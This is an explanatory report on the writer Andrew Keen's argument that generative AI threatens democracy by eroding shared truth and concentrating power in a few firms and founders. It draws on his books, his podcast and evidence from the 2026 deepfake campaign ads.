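# Andrew Keen's view of AI as a political danger to democracy

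## Who Andrew Keen is and what he argues about AI

Andrew Keen, born in London around 1960, is a British-American writer and broadcaster who has criticised Silicon Valley since the mid-2000s. He has written four books on how the internet affects culture, the economy and politics, and he hosts the interview programme *Keen On America*. In recent years he has regularly discussed generative AI, software that is trained on large collections of existing material and produces text, images, sound or video on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, made by the San Francisco company OpenAI. Judging by his books and broadcasts, Keen regards generative AI as a danger to democracy because of its effects on what citizens can still believe and who ends up with the money and power, and his reasons have little to do with machines escaping human control.

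### From founder to critic

Before working in technology, Keen earned a history degree in London and a master's in political science at Berkeley, then taught modern history and politics at universities in Massachusetts. In 1995 he founded Audiocafe.com, an early internet music company, with money from Intel and SAP. It folded in April 2000. According to a profile on the personal site Mythos, Keen says that experience and the Web 2.0 boom of 2005 and 2006 turned him against Silicon Valley's "glib optimism" that founders could become immensely rich while everyone else benefited too.

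Web 2.0 was the mid-2000s name for websites whose users make the content, such as blogs, YouTube and Wikipedia. In an essay for *The Weekly Standard* in early 2006, Keen called it a "grand utopian movement" and likened it to the communist society that Karl Marx had described. He objected to its worship of the amateur and its contempt for gatekeepers such as editors and publishers, who decide what reaches the public and answer for its accuracy. Their accountability matters as much as their choice of what to publish, because an anonymous blogger who publishes a false story can avoid the blame a newspaper editor would face.

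Four books followed:

- In *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007), Keen argued that free, user-made content was ruining the trained professionals who had produced reliable news and good culture.
- In *Digital Vertigo* (2012), he argued that social networks such as Facebook push people to live in public, at the cost of privacy and solitude.
- In *The Internet Is Not the Answer* (2015), he argued that the internet had enriched a handful of giant companies and left most of its users worse off.
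- In *How to Fix the Future* (2018), he turned to remedies, among them regulation, education and pressure from workers and consumers.

Keen has close ties to the industry he writes about. The Christian Science Monitor's *'The Internet Is Not the Answer' challenges 'the centers of digital power'* recounts his visit to FailCon, a San Francisco conference where entrepreneurs celebrate failure as an education. He heard Travis Kalanick of Uber boast there about an earlier start-up that had ended up in litigation. Keen had also had a start-up fail by then, but he drew a less positive lesson from it. He still lives in San Francisco, and he discloses in his episode notes (the written introduction to each programme) that he is married to Cassandra Knight, a Google vice-president who runs litigation and discovery.

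Broadcasting now makes up more of Keen's output than books do. He began *Keen On* in 2010 at TechCrunch, a technology news site, and by April 2026 his *Keen On America* had run to nearly 2,900 episodes. Most have nothing to do with technology. In one week that month, for example, his guests discussed slavery in Virginia, the American evangelical church and the history of liberalism. AI comes up mainly in a weekly conversation with Keith Teare, a co-founder of TechCrunch who publishes the newsletter *That Was the Week*. Teare is an investor and is optimistic about nearly everything Silicon Valley does, and Keen states his opinions on AI most freely when disagreeing with him.

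Keen's interest in democracy doesn't depend on his interest in computers. He also hosts *How to Fix Democracy*, an interview series that spends much of its time on history. According to Humanity in Action's list, the fifth season covers the United States from the aftermath of the First World War to Franklin Roosevelt and the years after 1945.

### The argument in five steps

This report reconstructs Keen's argument from what he wrote about the internet and what he has said about AI since 2024. None of the four books is about generative AI, and he has not laid out his case against it as a formal argument, so the numbering and wording below are the report's own. The reconstruction also uses the term "shared truth" to mean a body of facts that political opponents accept, so that they can argue about what to do.

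1. Democracy needs shared truth. Citizens who cannot agree on what has happened cannot hold a useful argument about how to respond, or judge the people who govern them.
2. Generative AI makes convincing falsehood cheap, and it weakens the trusted sources that could correct it.
3. Democracy also needs power that citizens can check, through elections, courts, regulators and a free press.
4. The growth of AI puts power in the hands of a few firms and their founders, whom citizens did not elect and cannot easily remove.
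5. AI is therefore a political danger, even if it never escapes human control.

The argument has two parts, one about knowledge (steps 1 and 2) and one about power (steps 3 and 4), and either would be enough to support the conclusion. Showing that fake videos don't sway voters would answer the worry about knowledge but not the one about power. A government could also break up every large AI company and still have voters who no longer know which recordings to believe.

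Each route also depends on a step that needs evidence. Easily produced falsehoods do political harm only if people believe them, or become so suspicious that they stop believing accurate reports as well. The argument about power works only if the wealth of AI firms turns into influence that voters and their governments can't undo, because a company can be enormously rich and still be subject to the law. Most of the serious disagreement with Keen is about these two steps, rather than about whether democracy needs facts and limits on power, which few people would dispute.

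The fifth step sets Keen apart from the people who fear AI most. They mainly worry about losing control of a system that is more capable than its makers and pursues aims nobody intended. The danger Keen describes doesn't require such a system and can arise even when AI does exactly what its owners ask.

### Telling Keen's view from his guests'

Keen's argument is hard to document because he interviews people for a living. He asks far more than he asserts, often to provoke, and many of the gravest warnings about AI on his programme come from other people.

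Keen's interview questions can easily be mistaken for his own views. According to episode notes on *Podcasts about Andrew Keen*, an ivy.fm directory page, he asked the British military strategist Jack Watling on 13 June 2026 whether Anthropic and OpenAI could become geopolitical players, more powerful than countries such as Brazil or Japan. Watling said no. He argued that Russia's oligarchs had made the same mistake in the 1990s and that the American government could break the AI companies "in an instant". Quoted alone, the question could make Keen seem to predict that AI companies will outgrow the state, but the notes don't include his own answer.

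The same difficulty arises in *How to Fix Democracy*. The notes to an October 2025 episode include the question of whether AI is a threat to democracy or a chance to renew it, and the historian Derek Leebaert answers by calling for transparency, accountability and common-sense regulation. On *Keen On America*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that government by AI would be a dystopia even if the machine made perfect decisions, because democracy is the process of deciding as well as the result. The argument is good and closely fits the reconstruction above, but Keen's notes clearly attribute it to Schneier.

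Other notes separate Keen's views from his guests' less clearly. In April 2026 Keen introduced the political writer Adrian Wooldridge, who thinks that big technology companies spread misinformation and manipulate people's choices. The introduction first attributes claims to Wooldridge, with "Wooldridge insists" and "he argues", but a few lines later it states without attribution that Silicon Valley "is turning all of us into idiots". Keen may well agree, or he may equally be summarising Wooldridge's book enthusiastically, and the wording doesn't show which.

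Keen's choice of guests doesn't show what he thinks about AI either, because he invites people with opposing views and an invitation doesn't imply agreement. The technology journalist Jacob Ward has been on the programme to warn of AI's threat to humanity, and Keen introduced him as someone who had been ahead of events. Teare has been on to explain, in the words of one episode title, that AI is not dangerous.

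Only Keen's statements on air and his first-person writing in books, essays and episode notes should count as his views. His choice of guests and questions shows only what interests him. Anything pieced together from separate remarks is an inference and should be labeled as one. Unsigned summaries, such as the lists of "takeaways" that refer to him as "Andrew", are usable as a record of who said what, though slightly less reliable than his own prose.

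Even his first-person remarks need some care. "Ambivalence is my middle name," Keen wrote in a note about Elon Musk, and he exaggerated only slightly. Politics isn't always what draws him to AI, either. In November 2026 Keen, in *An AI Communion of Saints*, wrote that he had always suspected its "metaphysical potential" to be the most intriguing thing about it. The occasion was an article about Americans who summon spirits through ChatGPT. (He concluded that AI was probably a digital replica of traditional faith.)

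### How much of the argument Keen has made himself

Under that rule, some steps of the argument rest on much firmer ground than others.

The claim about shared truth is the oldest, and it comes mostly from the years before generative AI. In the introduction to *Trying to Convince Jeff Jarvis the Internet is Bad for Democracy*, an interview for the website Literary Hub, Keen described his ten-year debate with Jarvis, a journalism professor who believed that the digital revolution had enriched democracy. As the title shows, Keen disagreed. The link to AI appeared in late 2024, when the writer David Masciotra took over as host of Keen On and interviewed Keen about his first book. According to the notes for *Episode 2253 Andrew Keen revisits Cult of the Amateur*, both men thought that the damage Web 2.0 had done to culture and politics still mattered a great deal. The notes also raise the possibility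 of a rewritten edition for the AI age. Keen readily listed his mistakes, such as having dismissed Google's $1.65 billion purchase of YouTube. That misjudgment was about business and doesn't affect his political argument, but it is a reason to be wary of his forecasts.

Keen has said surprisingly little recently to support the claim that AI makes falsehoods easy to produce, given how central it is. The closest he comes is a joke about a bot that imitated him, which Teare used to present their weekly programme while Keen was in Europe in June 2026. In *Payback’s a Bitch, Baby!*, Keen called the imitation "chillingly authentic" and said it sounded more interesting than the original. The incident shows that an ordinary podcast can now produce a passable copy of a well-known broadcaster, but not that anyone was fooled, and Keen drew no lesson from it about elections. Reading it as a warning about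 democracy is an inference, though a fairly natural one because Keen has spent twenty years defending gatekeepers.

Keen's newest piece in Literary Hub's archive is "Against Technocracy", from May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT was released. An older piece, from 2016, is titled "Why Do We Trust a Corporation More Than The Government?" Keen was evidently asking who holds power, and who can check it, well before he asked this about AI companies.

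Keen says far more about power itself, and gives his own opinions on it. In the autumn of 2024 he wrote of a "dramatic concentration of wealth and power" in the AI economy, and remarked that even Teare seemed nervous about it. A year later he accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of trying to be "the punter and the house" at once in a multi-trillion-dollar bet on ChatGPT. In the same note he coined the word "enstatification" for the American state's growing role in directing the economy, including AI firms. In the summer of 2026, when Congress took up a bill to require a kill switch for AI, Keen's *Kill Bill or Kill Keith* treated Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for the bill as cynical.

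Keen's arguments don't amount to a dislike of everyone who runs an AI company. In March 2026 the programme devoted an episode to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who was then suing the Trump administration. "Whether you like Amodei or not, at least he's a leader," Keen said. In his note on Musk, Keen rejects the idea that innovators are naturally progressive because they say they want to improve life for everybody, which leaves room for him to admire one of them. The political problem remains, since a democracy that relies on its most powerful businessmen having principles has no check on the ones who don't.

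Keen's conclusion that AI is a political danger even if machines never escape human control also has good support. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young German writer on AI, predicted that superintelligence (machines that reason far better than people) was only years away and said the future could be seen first in San Francisco. Keen replied that he lived there and saw "excessive wealth, massive homelessness and the super stupidity of a liberal ruling class".

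Keen's most emphatic statement about AI and politics, though, fits neither route in the reconstruction. In mid-2025 he wrote that tens of millions of people would lose their jobs to AI over the next couple of decades, and that most would not find other work. He called Teare's promised age of abundance a myth and instead expected "economic scarcity that will utterly transform our societies and politics". He put the crisis at around 2030, and that date makes this the easiest of his claims to prove wrong. He did not say what the transformed politics would look like, but it is a modest inference that he doesn't expect democracy to come through unharmed. That would give him a third route to his conclusion, since mass unemployment might wreck the political system even if people agreed on every fact and the AI industry had a hundred competing firms.

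## Misinformation and the loss of shared truth

Keen developed his argument about truth long before generative AI, in *The Cult of the Amateur* and the *Weekly Standard* essay that led to it. He was then criticizing people with blogs and cheap cameras. Much of his reasoning also applies to AI, and some of it fits AI better than it fitted bloggers, but the evidence from the 2024 and 2026 elections supports only part of it.

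### How free content was supposed to damage public debate

Keen's argument starts from the fact that newspapers, record companies and encyclopedias pay trained people and recover the cost through advertising and sales, while amateurs compete for the same audience with free work. He claimed that every free listing on Craigslist took a paid one from a local newspaper, and that every visit to Wikipedia took a customer from an encyclopedia such as *Britannica*. The Craigslist claim is overstated, because many people who post free listings would never have paid for one. As advertising moved online, he argued, newspapers would have less to spend on investigations and foreign correspondents. His 2006 essay, quoted in the rebuttal *Web 2.0 is Marxism?*, already described newspapers as "in freefall".

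When those businesses shrink, their editors and publishers lose their jobs or their authority, and readers have to judge for themselves who knows the subject and who is honest. In a June 2007 NPR interview carried by Michigan Public, Keen told John Ydstie that the so-called democratisation of media was producing a "new oligarchy" whose members nobody could name. An anonymous post attacking a politician may come from an angry voter or from a publicist posing as one, and readers have little way to tell which if no editor has checked.

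Public debate suffers last, and on NPR Keen called the result "opinion chaos". The Week's *The Cult of the Amateur* summarises his book and dates from a time when YouTube users posted 65,000 videos a day. It describes his view that the flood favoured propaganda and "shrill opinion" over objective analysis. Keen also quoted the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who worried that intellectuals lose their power to focus a debate once everyone is reading unedited stories. Habermas's concern is close to the idea of shared truth, because people need to be arguing about the same things to disagree usefully.

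Keen's argument depends on bad material driving out good. In *Collaborative Society* (2020), Dariusz Jemielniak and Aleksandra Przegalinska argue that he is right wherever poor free work puts better work out of business, but that some amateur communities produce work about as good as that of professionals.

### Objections to the book

The most useful favorable review of the book, by Michiko Kakutani of the *New York Times*, survives as Newswatch's *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007). She called the book "a shrewdly argued jeremiad" but complained that its later chapters digressed into rants about online gambling and pornography. Other readers were much more critical of the book.

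Some reviewers disputed Keen's economics. The Register (2007) granted that blogging paid badly. Guy Kawasaki, who wrote one of the fifty most popular blogs in the world, had 2.5 million hits in 2006 and earned $3,350 from Google's advertising. But it pointed out that sites founded by experienced journalists and publishers, such as CNet, Salon and Engadget, were making real money. On this view, professionals would survive by moving online. That's a fair reply to the claim that free content kills professional work in general, though a site that reviews gadgets can cover its costs far more easily than a news bureau in Baghdad.

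The charge of factual error was more embarrassing, because Keen was arguing that publishers protect the public from unreliable work, and a large commercial publisher had published his book with errors in it. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor whom Keen had attacked in both the essay and the book, published a long list of mistakes, including misstatements of his own views, and set up a wiki where readers could add more. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who had since started an encyclopedia that gave experts a larger role, thought Keen had written a caricature of a position but still called the book "a much-needed Web 2.0 reality check".

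Keen answered, in an interview that Datamation carries, that he had written an intentionally provocative polemic, not a balanced account, and that he expected better books to follow. This excuses the book's one-sidedness but not getting facts wrong, which is what Keen accused the amateurs of doing.

Critics also called him an elitist, and they could cite his essay as evidence. In a passage excerpted in PJ Media's *How I Learned To Stop Worrying And Love Web 2.0* (2006), he mocked the belief that everyone, "even the most poorly educated and inarticulate amongst us", should use digital media to express themselves. When Ydstie suggested on NPR that gatekeepers often protect the rich and powerful, Keen called the suggestion "neo-Marxist". He said most editors and publishers love their work, do it as well as they can, and belong to an elite "through meritocracy, not through birth". This is a reasonable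 enough defence of editors' motives, but well-meaning editors with similar backgrounds can still all miss the same story. The blogs Keen disliked were one way for other people to report it.

### The argument about democracy

Keen was mostly defending culture in 2007. He made the political case more fully on 18 May 2010, in a debate at the National Press Club on whether unchecked information on the internet threatens democracy. Keen and Farhad Manjoo, then the technology columnist at *Slate*, argued that it does. Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, and Micah Sifry of the Personal Democracy Forum argued that it doesn't, and Sifry said he was astounded that anybody would defend the proposition. Nieman Lab's *Andrew Keen on why “the Internet is ideology”* (2010) has long extracts from the debate.

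Keen himself thought the proposition "a little dodgy." He objected mainly to Wales's remark that democracy is all about the people deciding. Keen replied that the United States is a representative democracy and that its purpose is to find educated, capable politicians who will make wise decisions on everyone's behalf. He feared that enthusiasts would use the internet to argue that experts of every kind were unreliable and that "the people" should replace them. His main question was whether a medium in which everyone becomes an author would produce better-informed citizens.

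This is a narrower idea of democracy than most people hold, and his case about AI doesn't depend on it. Voters need reliable facts whether they are choosing representatives or deciding questions directly. Someone could reject everything Keen said about elites that evening and still agree that citizens need shared facts.

Manjoo, who is on Keen's side, wrote *True Enough* about people's tendency to gather with others like themselves. If that tendency is why citizens no longer agree on facts, better gatekeepers won't help much, because people who distrust an editor can read someone else.

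### When a machine replaces the amateur

Keen now counts his dismissal of YouTube among the book's mistakes. It was also at odds with his own argument. The book listed YouTube among the new companies that were taking audiences away from the old media, which should have made it worth a great deal to Google. The Keen On America notes to his interview with Masciotra suggest marking the book's twentieth anniversary in 2027 with a "Cult of the Amateur 2.0" for the AI age. Until Keen writes it, readers can only infer what the book would say about AI.

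Generative AI makes it considerably harder to tell experts from amateurs. In 2007 an amateur's work usually showed rough but useful signs of its origin, such as bad spelling, poor lighting or a webcam in a bedroom. AI removes those signs because a person with no training can now produce a clean article or a studio-quality video in minutes. The quantity of material also no longer depends on how many people have the time and the urge to make it.

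The charge of elitism is also much weaker against Keen's criticism of AI. He could sound contemptuous of ordinary people when he complained about bloggers, but objecting to a flood of synthetic video doesn't insult self-taught film-makers.

Accountability is harder to assess. Keen complained that nobody could find the blogger. OpenAI and Google have addresses, lawyers and regulators, and they can build filters that stop their models from imitating a politician, so in one respect their AI is easier to police than millions of anonymous amateurs. But the company supplies the tool while someone else decides what to make with it, so each can blame the other. People can also run some models on their own computers, out of reach of any filter. Where the filters do work, the companies become gatekeepers themselves, which raises the question of who gave them that role.

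The notes to an interview with the artist Eryk Salvaggio on Keen's programme, Keen On America, describe an AI age "in which we can no longer trust anything we see". The phrase introduces Salvaggio's work, so it can't count as Keen's own position.

### The fake James Talarico

The 2026 race for the United States Senate in Texas is a good test because it produced a blatant falsehood. In September the campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, released an AI-generated video called "King James" in which a fake version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, delivers a monologue on gender and Christianity that Talarico never gave. According to The Advocate, the fake Talarico says that God was nonbinary, describes Jesus as a "radical feminist" and calls himself "a Christian who hates Christianity". *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports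 that he also writes in a Bible with a crayon. Talarico replied that his opponents were lying about him and that he had tried to ban such deepfakes through legislation.

The video is a surprisingly poor fit for Keen's 2007 argument about anonymous amateurs and disappearing gatekeepers. A professional campaign produced it for Paxton, then the attorney general of Texas, who appears at the end. Reporters at several national outlets still acted as gatekeepers by identifying the monologue as a fabrication. Keen had hoped that representative democracy would bring forward educated, high-quality politicians, but this falsehood came from a leading politician's own campaign.

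An earlier video is less outrageous but in some ways more troubling. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, released an ad in which a lifelike Talarico talks to the camera for more than a minute. According to Dale's *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, it was the committee's first deepfake to keep a candidate talking so convincingly for so long. The fake Talarico reads out the real one's past social media posts and comments on them. IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico* noted that the video carried an "AI GENERATED" label, which critics thought viewers could easily miss. The committee's spokeswoman defended the ad by saying that Democrats were panicking at hearing Talarico's "own words", as The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reported. Viewers can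 dismiss a man with a crayon as a crude joke, but it is much harder to separate real posts from invented commentary when the same convincing face delivers both.

Democrats have made deepfakes too. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, has often used them to mock Donald Trump.

### Exposure and persuasion

Political campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in 2024. In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, Deck (2026) took the $187 million total from a Poynter report and wrote that it was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated video ads by 11 October, and Rogelberg reported that more than 70% of them carried no AI disclosure.

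The project counts any ad made at least partly with AI, so its total includes a synthetic handshake that replaces stock footage as well as the fake Talarico. The total also includes the cost of showing the ads, which AI has not reduced. A campaign can fabricate a speech for very little money and still need millions of dollars to show it to voters. The $187 million is only a little over 1% of the $15 billion or more spent on the 2024 election cycle.

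In other respects the counts are too low. Federal law and many states don't require labels, and Michael Franz, the group's co-director, says in Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the group catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. The share of AI ads without a label is probably too low as well, because labelled ads are the easiest to find. The researchers find AI ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026).

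None of these numbers measures whether anyone changed their mind. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) make the best case that few people do. They reviewed the elections of 2023 and 2024, which commentators had expected AI to wreck, and concluded that the predicted effects hadn't happened and that politicians' own willingness to lie and break other norms mattered far more.

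Their explanation rests on decades of research into persuasion. Voters have loyalties that often formed early in life and their own views about whom to trust, and they encounter so much media that any single message has trouble reaching them. In one analysis that Simon and Altay cite, researchers combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. The same researchers ran nine new experiments and got the same result. In another study, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or views of the candidates. An eight-month online campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters affected turnout only slightly.

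That AI did little in 2024 is weak evidence on its own about 2026, because campaigns barely used it in their ads that year. The Wesleyan group found less than $50,000 of spending on ads that did. The persuasion research is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on who or what made the ad, but those experiments mostly tested ordinary campaigning. Watching a candidate appear to condemn himself in his own voice might affect voters differently from hearing a narrator attack him, and even a very small effect could decide a very close race.

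A more basic problem is that Simon and Altay ask about elections, while Keen's argument is about truth. They define democracy as a system in which competitive elections choose the rulers, so they look for effects on votes. Yet they also cite studies in which fact-checks reliably corrected people's false beliefs but hardly changed how they meant to vote. Misinformation could likewise create false beliefs without changing votes. A loyal Republican who watched "King James" and believed it would have voted for Paxton anyway. The election result would be the same, but he and his Democratic neighbour would now disagree about what Talarico had said. Research on votes can't rule out that kind of harm, which is the kind that concerns Keen.

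### Doubt about what is real

A fake can also do damage without fooling anybody. Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts feared voters would begin to doubt things that were real. Travis Ridout, another co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to conclude that they don't know what to believe and so won't believe anything.

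The Atlantic Council (2024) described a viral claim from the 2024 campaign that Kamala Harris's team had faked photographs of a crowd at one of her events, because her plane showed no reflection of the people. The plane was angled away from them. Thousands of people had attended, and journalists had taken their own pictures. The wider risk, which researchers call the "liar's dividend", is that once everyone knows convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as AI-generated.

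I find no comparable body of experiments here.

The evidence that AI is eroding trust is weaker than the evidence that ads rarely change votes, because Ridout was describing a temptation and the Harris episode is a single case. Trust was also falling for other reasons. The historian Derek Leebaert argued on How to Fix Democracy that, since well before AI, accelerating technological change had been making people lose trust in institutions and leaders more quickly. Simon and Altay add that alarming talk about AI and elections may itself reduce trust in democracy, which is awkward for Keen because he has spent two decades telling audiences how little they should believe online.

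Loss of trust is still the version of his argument that holds up best against the election research, because it doesn't depend on any voter believing a fake. That loss also makes professional journalism more valuable, since someone credible has to establish which footage is real, as with the crowd, and which is fake, as with the monologue.

That journalism is in mixed condition in late 2026, judging by other reports that Deck and Nieman Lab collected. *The Washington Post* had lost "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars over several years, which is roughly what Keen predicted for newspapers, but its management said it was close to breaking even. Yahoo had become the first company to join a collective scheme that pays publishers according to how much of their work an AI product uses. If such schemes spread, AI companies would pay for the reporting they draw on, which the free sites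 of 2007 mostly did not do.

Billy Penn, a local news site in Philadelphia, spent months looking into whether AI bots were running several other local news sites. On one of them, centraljersey.com, at least three journalists had author pages that listed stories they hadn't written and showed photographs of somebody else.

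## Power in the hands of a few firms and founders

Keen made his case about power in *The Internet Is Not the Answer*, published eight years after *The Cult of the Amateur*. He had blamed amateurs for ruining professionals in the earlier book, but his target was now the companies that published the amateurs' work, paid them nothing for it and kept the proceeds.

In the preface, which KGOU reprinted, Keen attacks a promise he attributes to Silicon Valley's evangelists, that the internet brings more value to everyone as more people join it. Some services do become more useful as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. But this gives people a reason to join whichever service is already biggest, so smaller rivals struggle however good they are. An open network can therefore produce a winner-take-all market, in which one or a few firms capture most of the customers and profit.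 Keen told the radio programme *Here & Now* that equal opportunity online was like a lottery, where anyone can buy a ticket but only one buyer in a million wins.

### Kodak and Instagram

The book's best-known example compares two photography companies. Keen visited Rochester, New York, where Kodak had been the largest employer, and found boarded-up shops and homeless people pushing their belongings along empty streets. *The Internet Is Not The Answer by Andrew Keen* (The Observer, 2015) reports that Kodak had filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012, with the loss of 47,000 jobs. Also in 2012, Facebook bought Instagram, a photo-sharing app with 13 full-time employees, for $1 billion. *Blaming the Internet Is Not the Answer* (Selinger, 2015) recounts that Keen compared those 13 employees with the 145,000 people who worked for Kodak in 1989.

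Selinger places all 145,000 Kodak workers in Rochester, but that figure is almost certainly the company's total payroll. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who made the same comparison before Keen did, gives "more than 140,000" for Kodak as a whole, in a passage that Vivek Kaul quotes. Keen was careless with a similar example in *10 reasons why the internet is not the answer* (2014), where he cited WeChat as a $19 billion start-up with 55 employees. He must have meant WhatsApp, which Facebook agreed to buy that year. WeChat belongs to the Chinese company Tencent.

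A bigger problem is that Facebook bought Instagram less than two years after its release, as The Christian Science Monitor noted, so the app can hardly have destroyed Kodak. Keen does blame the wider move to digital photography, but Selinger, who teaches in Rochester, complains that Keen says almost nothing about the decisions of executives at Kodak, which invented the digital camera. Some of the work also moved abroad instead of disappearing, and Keen leaves out the poorly paid workers in China and elsewhere who build the phones that people now use as cameras.

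The comparison is still useful as a point about ownership. Kodak paid wages to a large workforce, while the sale of Instagram enriched very few people. A company that needs tens of thousands of workers has to keep them reasonably content, and politicians have to care about their votes. Keen doesn't state this connection, but it is the best reason to treat the example as political.

### Data, privacy and influence

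Lanier thought Instagram's value came from its millions of unpaid users, and Keen makes the same argument about the internet economy. In The Saturday Evening Post's *The Internet Has Failed Us* (2015), he says venture capitalists call ordinary citizens "data factories". People post their photographs and personal details, the company studies them, and advertisers pay for the results, so a free service depends on surveillance. Keen also wrote that companies do this without users' consent. Selinger replied that users legally consent when they accept the terms of service, though he doubts that such consent means much.

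Keen had already described the harm to individuals in *Digital Vertigo* (2012). The book opens at the preserved body of Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher and prison architect, which University College London displays in a glass-fronted case on his instructions. Keen thinks social media users have put themselves on show much as Bentham did. Over breakfast in a former Oxford prison turned hotel, he told LinkedIn's founder, Reid Hoffman, that some people want to be let alone, and Hoffman could hardly believe it. The Times Higher Education reviewer found an argument about power in the book, because the networks snoop on nearly everyone while a few "super-nodes" get most of the attention, but complained that Keen plainly wanted to be a super-node himself. Publishers Weekly's reviewer objected that anyone can opt out of social media. That objection works less well against AI, since a company can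 train a model on things people posted years before they had heard of it.

Keen says least about how wealth and data turn into political influence. Prospect's reviewer understood him to mean that "the geeks" were inheriting political as well as economic power. But in his ten-point summary, Keen mentions power and wealth together, as if anyone who had one must have the other. To complete the argument, he would have to show how firms and founders gain political influence, perhaps through lobbying, campaign donations or officials' dependence on a company's services.

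Keen proposed a wave of legislation like the one that restrained the robber barons, the American industrialists of the late nineteenth century. Waters (2015) accepted in *Attacking the excesses and distortions of the Internet* that the internet had produced one of the biggest concentrations of corporate power ever, but said nobody yet knew how durable it was. Google's position has proved durable so far. Keen (2026) wrote in *Whoosh! That Really Was a Week in Tech* that by February 2026 the company was betting $185 billion of its search profits on AI.

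### Will AI be different?

Keen's AI argument appears in its most general form in episode notes from late 2024. He and Teare started from the claim that every digital revolution of the previous forty years had promised to decentralise power but seemed only to have recentralised it. Both doubted that AI would radically decentralise anything, though neither thought the outcome was inevitable.

Personal computers complicate this history. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) describes the California hackers who wanted small, cheap machines to replace the giant computers of companies such as IBM. They largely got what they wanted. The Apple II came out in 1977, just before Keen's forty years begin, and its successors put computers into ordinary homes throughout the period. But the profits did not spread as widely as the machines, and Microsoft became enormously rich by selling the software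 that ran on most of them.

Today's AI systems are large and expensive again, as mainframes were, which changes why a few firms might dominate. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but ChatGPT is useful even to someone whose friends have never tried it. The more likely cause of concentration in AI is the cost of chips, electricity and data centres, which the notes to an October 2025 episode put in the trillions of dollars. Keen doesn't distinguish between these two causes, but a lead that depends on cost could shrink quickly if good models became cheap to build.

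The power Keen worries about could belong to a company that dominates its market, the founder who controls the company, or a company and a government working together. He switches freely between these three, but they would harm democracy in different ways.

### One company and the whole AI stack

The AI stack is the set of layers in an AI business, from chips and data centres through models to the products people use. In October 2024 Keen and Teare compared building it to building a house. During the internet boom, companies such as Cisco laid the foundations, others put up the frame, and consumer companies such as Amazon did the decorating. They warned that with AI, OpenAI or Anthropic might build the entire house. Earlier that month, after OpenAI had raised $6.5 billion, they had discussed whether such platforms might end economic competition. They suggested people might become nostalgic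 for the days when Apple and Google shared the app market.

Market power alone doesn't endanger democracy. It could do so if, for example, regulators hesitated to punish a company because its software runs hospitals and courts, or if most voters got their news through one AI assistant, whose owner could then influence which claims about a candidate they heard. Keen's stack argument leaves out these steps. He came closest to supplying one in July 2026, when he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were backing the kill-switch bill to set their market dominance "in stone". A safety law can entrench large firms if they can afford to comply with it and small ones can't.

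Later events have counted against the prediction of a single owner. One takeaway from a mid-2025 episode was that the AI race isn't winner-take-all, with Anthropic as OpenAI's strongest competitor and Chinese models catching up. It isn't clear whether this was Keen's view or Teare's. In his introduction, Keen asked whether Teare had "finally lost his mind" for suggesting that OpenAI would soon be worth $10 trillion. By October 2025 OpenAI also had large deals with Nvidia, AMD and Oracle, which a company that owned the whole stack wouldn't have needed. Even so, Keen put "Winner-Take-All AI" in the title of a February 2026 episode whose notes describe a race with new leaders.

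Competition protects customers better than it protects voters, because rival companies can favor the same laws. OpenAI and Anthropic squabbled over Super Bowl advertisements that February, but by July they were supporting the same bill.

Open-weight models are a more serious challenge to Keen's argument. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. Chinese laboratories already release such models. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, published a letter calling for more AI of this kind, and Keen asked whether it might be the answer to the leading companies' dominance. A company would struggle to charge monopoly prices if somebody else gave away a product nearly as good. People who run a model on their own machines also keep their data to themselves, which answers part of Keen's complaint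 about surveillance.

His complaint about ownership is harder to answer this way. The most capable models need far more hardware than a household has, so many users of open models must rent it, often from companies as large as Amazon. The supply of free models may also depend on the expensive ones. Teare argued in July 2026 that Chinese laboratories had learned to train cheaply by distilling American models, which means training new models on their outputs. A town council that downloads a free model gets a useful tool but no say in where Amazon builds data centres or which politicians it lobbies.

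### Founders as rich as countries

Around September 2024 Keen wrote that "our supposedly common future" was vulnerable to the whims of imminent trillionaires like Elon Musk, whose wealth and power were eclipsing those of most nation-states. This worry would apply even if Musk's companies faced strong competitors in every market, because he would still have a vast fortune to spend as he liked.

The comparison with nation-states is loose, since even a poor country can raise taxes, pass laws and imprison people. The word "whims" is more apt, because a founder with firm control of his companies can spend heavily on an election, or change what his social network shows its users, without persuading many other people first, and voters can't remove him. In a February 2025 episode Keen was already referring to "the Trump-Musk alliance". Ben Tarnoff and Quinn Slobodian go further in their book *Muskism*,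 which they discuss with Jon Bateman in *Elon Musk Is Reinventing Capitalism* (2026). They argue that Musk has pioneered a form of capitalism that fuses technology with political power.

Keen doesn't explain how a rich man's whim becomes public policy, but one of his guests, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, does. According to Keen's notes on her book *Tech Coup*, she argues that technology companies have used "innovation" as an excuse to resist regulation and have begun to take power from governments.

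Wealthy founders don't always get their way, though. In early 2025 OpenAI's board rejected Musk's bid of about $100 billion for the company's non-profit arm, but voters had no part in the decision.

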